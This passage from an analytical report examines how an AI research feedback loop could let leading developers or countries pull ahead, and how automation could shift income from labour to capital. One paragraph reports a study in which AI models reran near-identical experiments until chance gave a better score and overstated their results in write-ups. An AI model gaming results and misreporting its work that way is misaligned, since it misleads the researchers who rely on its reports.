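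Someone with a different view of intelligence explosions can adjust for this. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them reached a 100-fold gap, or about 78%. Among the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5%. Keeping everything else in the model the same gives these results:

| Chance that λx is positive | Share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
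| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5%, as in Sytsma's range | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Sytsma also had to guess the ranges for learning and deployment, so these figures aren't real probabilities either. But they show how much of the main result comes from one assumption.

The upper limit for λx also depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma took an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumed that half of the improvement would affect the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra progress would stay with the leader. These assumptions give a λx of about 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. If only a twentieth of the extra progress stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1, and only about a quarter of the range would be positive.

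The model can't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson because it assumes a value for the share of progress that the leader keeps. It is more useful for working out what different values would imply. If rivals quickly copied nearly everything, a leader would need strong learning from deployment and heavy investment in hardware to pull away. If they copied little, a strong enough research feedback loop could let the leader pull away without either.

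Sytsma also assumes that the follower copies at a steady rate, however far behind it is. But a large gap might give the follower more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that this would make some gaps level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. It could also prevent some gaps from becoming large. The model includes only two economies, so it leaves out third countries that could supply both sides or ally against the leader.

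### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would combine the follower's delay with the speed of progress, because either alone can be misleading. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and progress then becomes four times as fast. The rival would have to cut its delay to about six weeks to stay equally close in capability. If it only cut the delay to three months, the amount of progress separating it from the leader would double.

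Researchers would also need to know how much of a leader's progress comes from ideas that nobody else has. They could look back at important improvements in each developer's models and check whether rivals had already discovered them independently. If one company regularly made a large share of the advances and kept them private for a long time, its lead would be much more likely to last. If rivals usually found the same methods within weeks, even a company with many secrets would gain little from them.

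There is already some evidence that better AI helps its developers move faster. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding product, said that productivity rose so much while OpenAI was using its Astra model privately that the company brought some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Liberty also reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

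This suggests a private model can help its developer build the next product, but that isn't enough to show that λx is positive. Rivals have private models too, and launching products sooner is different from making discoveries sooner. A better test would be whether the developer with the best internal model consistently increased its lead before rivals got access to something similar. If rivals kept catching up anyway, copying would still be stronger than the research feedback.

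Researchers could test the dispute about copying more directly by giving one team the latest AI and another team a model six months older, then asking the second team to reproduce what the first had built. If the older model sped up copying nearly as much as the newer one sped up invention, Davidson's objection would be strong. Kokotajlo's position would look more plausible if the second team kept falling further behind as the models improved.

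In competition between countries, how fast physical capital can be built could decide whether a lead grows or shrinks, even if AI software spread slowly. A country that starts with 10% of the world's physical capital, while everyone else's stays the same, needs a little over three doublings to own more than half. If its capital doubles every three months, this takes less than ten months, and a rival six months behind in AI would have little time to respond. If its capital doubles every year, this takes more than three years, and the rival could have equally good AI for most of that period.

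## How fast progress could become and how close rivals are

The best released AI models are only a few months apart. Progress has sped up, partly because AI is helping with the research, but it is uncertain whether that help will become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

### How much progress has already sped up

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would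 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, but results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

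Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this may raise the pace only once, while a feedback loop from AI doing research could raise it repeatedly.

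### When the feedback loop would sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be for acceleration to become self-sustaining. That is, AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed.

In one model of AI progress, better AI increases research effort, which improves software, which produces better AI. Better software here is more efficient, meaning developers need less computing power to train an AI to a given level. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

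The loop sustains itself if:

return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to software > 1

The return to research is the percentage improvement in software from 1% more research effort, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so their estimate is 1.

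They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate the response of AI to software at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The other term is how much an extra point raises research productivity, and it has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the product of the two to exceed 1.

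If a one-point gain in a model's score makes research 15% more productive, the extra research is just enough to produce another one-point gain, which does the same again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure has probably been lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported becoming about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To average 15%, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

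A loop below the threshold could still more than double the pace of progress before it stops adding to it. At 9%, each point leads to about 0.6 of another point, which leads to about 0.36 of another, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.5 points for each original one. METR's finding that progress has doubled therefore doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

### How weak the estimates are

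The 9% figure comes from employees' opinions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it judged the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. More productive staff still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so total research effort rises less than their productivity does.

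The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency at the frontier range from 2.5 times, which covers only the first stage of training, to 10 times for the whole process, the figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

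| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 6 times | 3 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

If software efficiency has been growing sixfold a year, the threshold is about equal to the estimate of what AI already contributes. So the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well.

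Software may have improved faster than researchers estimated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power the company used to train its models. Researchers generally estimate software progress as whatever improvement computing power can't explain, so if developers used less computing power than researchers thought, software must have improved more. But Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so this doesn't mean that software could advance as quickly without it.

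Each extra point also probably contributes more than the one before. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% figure is an average over a period when AI went from being of doubtful use to writing most of the code at leading companies. The most recent point could be worth more than 15% even if the average was 9%. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

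### What could happen after full automation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a later stage, when AI can do all the research. Every improvement in software would then increase the number or quality of AI researchers working on the next one. The paper's authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academics.

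They use a return to research, r, estimated from past progress in three areas of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Once AI does all the work, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The speed of software progress is proportional to:

A^(λ − β)

A is software quality, λ measures how strongly research output responds to more labour, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

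With β unchanged, an r of 1.2 would lengthen the 17 months to about two and a half years, and an r of 1.9 would shorten them to about nine months. The uncertainty is wider than this range, because in two of the three areas the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which there would be no lasting acceleration.

A takeoff on the central path would be hard to classify as slow or fast. Institutions would have more than a year after full automation, but most of the change would come near the end. The first doubling would take over four months and the ninth about two weeks.

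### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions. Diminishing returns are already part of r, but past data may overstate the return because computing power was growing at the same time. Some algorithms help much more at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as its predecessor in small training runs and 91 times at the scale at which it was introduced in 2017. If developers stopped adding computers, discoveries like this might be worth much less.

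Computing power and data could also run short. If larger models require proportionally larger experiments, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether they do, since researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. Internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but checking answers in biology often requires slow laboratory work.

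Some research tasks may remain hard to automate, and the people doing them would then limit the pace, however quickly AI did everything else. Training time could also limit it, since a training run can last three months or more, which is longer than most of the doublings on the central path. To keep to that path, developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much quicker.

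The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate quickly on tasks with checkable answers than on others. A developer might then have systems that are extraordinary at software, mathematics and perhaps hacking but still mediocre at running a factory or negotiating a treaty. Those systems would give it a dangerous advantage in attacking computer networks but a much smaller one in the wider economy.

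### How close AI is to doing the research

AI can now do much longer tasks than it could a few years ago. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend to tasks lasting several months by mid-2028. They also report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

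AI has done less well in tests of whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better training method, and gave each 3,000 hours on AI chips. They compared the results with a human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

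Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had probably memorised the human method, came closer but still didn't match it. They had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. The test covered a single invention, but it is good evidence that these models could not replace a research team.

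In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar gap between test scores and performance at work. The two models had the highest scores on the Epoch index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 AI research tasks and notes that common benchmarks miss much of the work's difficulty, such as coordinating five projects with no clear measure of success.

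Even so, forecasts have become much more aggressive. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines software efficiency with computing power, would triple by 2029. AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

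Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the schedule in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of the year. Extrapolations like these are reasonable warnings, but they depend on the last tasks being about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which Owen and Bye's results give reason to doubt.

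### How far apart the leading models are

The leading companies are close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, or roughly one a month, so OpenAI's lead amounted to about two months of progress.

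Even this lead depended on the subject. Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering, which probably matters more for automating AI research. So a company can have the best model overall without having the strongest feedback loop.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are slightly further behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that these models trail the best closed models by four months. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so four months is also a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States. The real gap could be smaller if Chinese developers keep better models to themselves, or larger if the tests miss weaknesses that show up in real work.

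All of these comparisons use released models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's report on one of its Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and METR's estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was about 1.9. If a developer uses a new model privately for three months before release, users of an open model four months behind its released products are seven months behind its researchers. Nobody outside the companies can measure this part of the gap reliably, and the laws on reporting internal use are patchy.

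### Who has the computing power

Two companies with equally good models can have very different research capacity. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so this would be enough for:

10 trillion ÷ 500,000 = 20 million AI researchers

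The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. But leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so after full automation their research capacity would depend mostly on how many chips they had.

This could create a lead where none existed. Suppose two companies automate research on the same day with identical software, but one has half the computing power and therefore runs half as many AI researchers. In Chan and colleagues' model, the company with more computing power reaches the tenfold speed-up after 17 months. The other takes about 45 months if it copies nothing, because research output in the model rises more than in proportion to labour. If output were only proportional to labour, the second company would still take 34 months.

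The same reasoning applies to countries. Restricting a rival's access to chips could slow the rival's automated research even if it had copied the world's best model. Outsiders know too little to say how large these differences are in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the figure that would matter most, how much developers spend on running AI for their own research.

A company with fewer chips may also be able to stay close to the leader for as long as the leader's methods leak out. In 2024, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing power on the final training of models it released, and the rest on experiments and other training. Chinese companies seem to divide theirs similarly. A follower that finds out which experiments succeeded can skip many of the ones that failed.

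### How capabilities reach rivals

Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's files or knowledge of how its owner built it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* raises distillation and talent as possible ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with the frontier.

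If one of those companies then releases its model openly, the abilities spread further, because other firms can adapt the model to their own needs and its original developer can't take it back or raise the price. A four-month delay suggests that the whole process is fast, although we can't tell from it how much is due to distillation and how much to independent research.

However, a rival can distill only the models it can access, so if a leader stopped selling its best model, distillation would give followers nothing new. Open models also do little for people without the computers to run them at scale. A small country could have almost the same software as OpenAI and still be unable to run 20 million AI researchers.

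### How the gaps compare with the length of a takeoff

The measured gaps between rivals are all shorter than the 17-month takeoff in Chan and colleagues' central case. No company would therefore win outright by Bostrom's simplest test, which requires the leader to finish its takeoff before anyone else starts. But a lead of a few months would matter far more at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning.

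Suppose every developer follows the central path with the same computing power, and each follower stays a fixed number of months behind. The table shows how many times more computing power a follower would need to match the leader's results.

| Follower's delay | When the leader automates research | When the leader's progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, as between OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.4 times | 6 times |
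| 4 months, as for open models | 1.9 times | 18 times |
| 7 months, for open models against a leader's private ones | 2.9 times | 52 times |

To keep the disadvantage at 1.9 times, open-model developers would have to cut their delay from four months to about two weeks. They might do so if AI sped up copying as much as it sped up research, but not by distilling models that the leader released only every few months.

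If progress remains at about twice its old pace, these gaps favour the followers. Four months is a small part of a ten-year takeoff, and a company that falls behind has many chances to recover. In an 18-month takeoff with gaps like today's, a few companies could pull far ahead of everyone else while still competing with each other, since more chips could partly make up for a sixfold disadvantage in software. A single winner becomes much more likely if one company also has several times its rivals' computing power, or keeps its best models private while they sell theirs.

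Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in hacking. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power.

The argument is more convincing for computer networks than for armies and economies, which also need weapons and factories. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects, and that the spread of technology could preserve some existing checks.

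## How automation divides income between capital and labour

Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Competition between AI developers helps decide which owners gain, but automation could also change how much income goes to owners overall.

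The usual starting point is a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces with given amounts of capital and labour. A common version is:

Y = A × (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and a is the weight on capital. The key parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. Economists call this production function a constant elasticity of substitution function because σ stays the same however much capital there is.

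If competition pays workers and machine owners what the last worker or machine adds to output, then:

capital share = aK^ρ ÷ (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

Suppose capital (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 and a is one third, so the capital share is also one third. Capital then grows a hundredfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10. The capital share rises to 3.33 ÷ (3.33 + 0.67), or about 83%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 0.01, and the capital share falls to about 0.5%.

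| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.5% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 33% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 83% | 4 times |

With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income falls from 67% to 17%, yet their wages quadruple because output is 16 times as high. With an elasticity of 0.5, workers receive nearly all income, but their wages only about double. The labour share is therefore a poor guide to living standards, though it matters a great deal if power is measured by share of income.

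When the elasticity is below one, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. This seems to describe the past fairly well. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robotics to change this, because robots that can do every job stay useful however many there are.

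### The race between automation and investment

Speed matters because machines can learn to do people's work faster than anyone can build enough machines to do it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which output requires many small tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a growing fraction, Φ. The elasticity between tasks is below one, since doing more of one task is not much use without the others. Their equations imply that, while labour is scarce:

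capital share ÷ labour share = (K ÷ L)^ρ × (Φ ÷ (1 − Φ))^(1/σ)

Building more machines lowers the capital share, as it does in the simpler formula when σ is below one, but automating more tasks raises it. So capital could take most of the income even if the elasticity never rose above one.

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases demand for the tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by pushing workers out of newly automated tasks and into the remaining ones, where they compete with each other. The productivity effect is stronger at first, but the competition between workers eventually outweighs it. Investment raises wages because more machines produce more of everything machines can make, which makes the human tasks that go with it more valuable.

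Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61% of tasks automated, 4.6 units of capital per worker, an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour share of 66%. Suppose AI raises the automated fraction to 80%. Their equations give these results, with starting output and wages set at 100:

| | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 80% automated, no new capital | 131 | 44 | 22% |
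| 80% automated, twice the capital | 214 | 119 | 37% |

The same automation either cuts wages by more than half or raises them by about a fifth, depending on how much people have invested. Capital growing by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, so workers would come out ahead if the automation took a decade. If it took one year, they would be much worse off until investment caught up. Workers' share of income falls in both cases.

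Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, the critical point comes when machines can do 82% of tasks. The remaining 18% are then too few to occupy everyone, so some people have to take work that machines could do, and competition pulls all wages down to the cost of using a machine for the same work. In this example, wages fall to 36% of their original level. In another example from Korinek and Suh, with more capital and less substitution between tasks, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. So rising wages would be weak evidence that workers are safe from a later fall.

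Their four main scenarios differ in how fast automation happens and whether any human tasks remain.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
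| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start recovering around year nine |

The periods of five and 20 years come from a forecast that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse however much people save, because people eventually have no tasks left. The bout of automation better shows how speed matters, because people always have some work that machines can't do, yet wages still fall because investment takes about nine years to catch up. That is long enough for many workers to lose their homes and savings, and for governments to change how they treat people who no longer earn much.

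Korinek and Suh also calculate how quickly automation can continue without ending wage growth. With their numbers, capital in a highly automated economy grows by 18% a year in the long run, which leads to these results:

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 20% | None, after a collapse |

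Faster automation is good for wages until it reaches 9% a year, because there is plenty of capital available for the newly automated tasks. Above that rate, investment can't keep up with automation. At 15%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, which grows by 18% a year, so workers' share of income shrinks. The exact percentages depend on how fast capital can grow. If it could grow by only 6% a year, wages would do best with automation at 3% a year and would collapse above 6%.

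A government that cared only about wages could therefore try to hold automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so in year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would lose a little output at first and eventually almost all the output it could have had. People might also choose to keep some jobs human, such as judge and priest, which would help wages in the same way.

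One extension of the model adds a resource nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, which eventually limits investment. When this resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. In another extension, AI also automates research, and the better technology makes everyone's work more productive. Wages can then rise again after a collapse, even while the labour share keeps falling.

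### When wages depend on the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers what happens after AGI, when computers could do any job given enough computing power. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, separates work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that people or machines must do more and more of for the economy to keep growing, which probably includes producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. It might include hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps the work of academic economists.

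Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If some of it were left to people alone, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and this would hold back the whole economy. People may still be the only ones doing some supplementary work. Although computers could do it, enough people are willing to do it cheaply that the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

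In both kinds of work, the cost of computing limits pay. If a computer can do an accountant's job for $20 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay an accountant more than that. Wages don't fall to zero, because using the computer for accounting means not using it for something else. But they stop rising with the size of the economy, which now grows by adding computers. As computing power increases, the labour share approaches zero:

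labour share ≤ human computing power ÷ (human computing power + machine computing power)

Here human computing power means the amount of machine computing needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. At the middle of the range for the brain, eight billion people have about 800,000 times as much computing power as today's machines. Machines would need nearly 20 doublings to match them, at which point the limit on the labour share would be one half. Seven more doublings would bring the limit below 1%. Those seven would take seven years if computing power doubled annually and 14 if it doubled every two years. These figures are rough because AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

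Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could set up an area without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AGI economy, moving there would raise total output, and in competitive markets they would already have moved. The argument applies to total wages, so some occupations could lose badly while others gained. It fails if people and AI need the same scarce resources, because people in the area without AI might be unable to afford land or energy.

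Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's finding that wages can collapse mainly because the two start from different economies. In Restrepo's comparison, the economy before AGI has no computing power, and its output comes from human work alone. Korinek and Suh's workers also end up no worse off than they would be without any machines, but today's workers already earn more than that because they use so many machines. Automation lets the owners run those machines without workers. An area without AI would need factories, trucks and power stations to match today's wages, and most of its residents don't own any.

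The pace of automation depends on whether firms are short of computing power or better software. When computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only once they can afford to, and workers move gradually to other tasks. Total wages rise throughout. When computing power is plentiful and only software is holding firms back, each breakthrough takes effect immediately. A group of workers may lose the last task they do better than a machine overnight, along with the extra pay they earned for it. An intelligence explosion in software would be closer to this second case if developers already had enough chips to use it everywhere. If every new use had to wait for another data centre, people would have more time to adjust.

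The title of Restrepo's paper, "We Won't Be Missed", refers to people's loss of influence. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI their absence would hardly matter.

### What current figures show

American workers are receiving an unusually small share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) puts the labour share in the non-farm business sector at 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 and down from 53.7% in the first quarter, as reported by GDN Online. By another measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

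Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that the US labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001. AI does not explain most of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports three explanations that Barr drew from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Globalisation has also moved some well-paid jobs abroad.

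The recent gains in productivity also came largely from changes that predate the AI boom, according to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, lists a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after companies overhired during the pandemic, and investment in equipment. In the second quarter, output grew by 1.7% and hours worked by only 0.3%, while pay was flat or slightly down after inflation. Daco thinks the labour share could fall below 50%. Roytburg points out that wages followed productivity in the 1990s, once cheaper software had spread beyond the leading companies, but that AI may not keep to the same timetable.

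Part of the fall in the labour share may also come from how the government measures it. Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), points out that the official figure counts import duties and similar taxes as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If a firm sells $100 of goods, pays $53 in wages and pays $5 in new duties, the official labour share is 53%, but workers receive 56% of the remaining $95. After correcting for this, Prakken found no fall in the labour share between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

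This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI has already moved income from workers to owners. But Prakken's data end before the second quarter, so they can't show what has happened since. Taxes are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because corporate profits have reached a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

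The job market is weak but has not collapsed. In February, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (Barr, 2026) said the job market had slowed through the previous summer and was stabilising. By November, unemployment was 4.0% and employers had cut 6,000 jobs in a month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

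These numbers leave out people companies would have hired without AI, and companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The construction jobs are a small example of investment supporting demand for labour, as in Korinek and Suh's model, but they last only while the building continues. Labour's share of income can also fall while unemployment stays low. In the hundredfold example with an elasticity of 2, everyone still has a job when workers' share reaches 17%.

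### Why ownership matters

A high capital share concentrates income only if a few people own the capital. If everyone owned an equal part of every company, the capital share could rise to 100% and leave incomes equal. Actual ownership is very unequal. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found that the richest 10% of American households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held about 2%. The richest 1% held about a third, and the richest 0.1% held a sixth.

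Suppose every household earns the same wage and every kind of wealth earns the same return. Raising the capital share from one third to 83% would then change the division of income as follows:

| | Share of wealth | Share of income before | Share of income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 75% | 32% | 64% |
| Bottom half | 2% | 34% | 10% |

The change raises the average income of households in the richest tenth from about five times that of households in the bottom half to 32 times. If output also grew 16-fold, as in the earlier example, the bottom half would earn almost five times as much as before but have much less weight in any contest that money can influence.

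The real change could be larger, because poorer households tend not to own the assets that automation is likely to make more valuable. Trammell and Patel note that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots, so automation is unlikely to raise its value much. Company shares probably will gain value, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. EconoTimes reports that even households in the richer half but below the top tenth hold only 17% of publicly traded shares.

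AI companies have been even harder for ordinary people to invest in. Private companies held 19% of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8% in 2000. They think one reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it wants to keep secret. Large investors can examine such a company privately before buying, but small investors can't. A company may also do most of its growing before it sells shares to the public.

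Nearly all of Anthropic's rise in value had gone to founders, employees and private investors before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of Anthropic, but the shares on offer were only about 5% of the company. Some of the public already owned AI developers indirectly, since Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

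Owning shares is also different from having control. Someone with a few hundred dollars of Anthropic stock in a pension fund would benefit if the company did well, but would have no real say in what its AI did. Spreading shares widely would do much more to protect people's incomes than to give them power over the companies.

The speed of a takeoff affects which owners gain most. Korinek and Suh expect AI chips to earn unusually high returns while they are scarce, and ordinary returns once manufacturers have made enough of them. In a slow takeoff, the high returns could disappear long before AI did most of the work. In a fast one, the owners of the first large data centres might earn high returns throughout the period when the economy was changing most.

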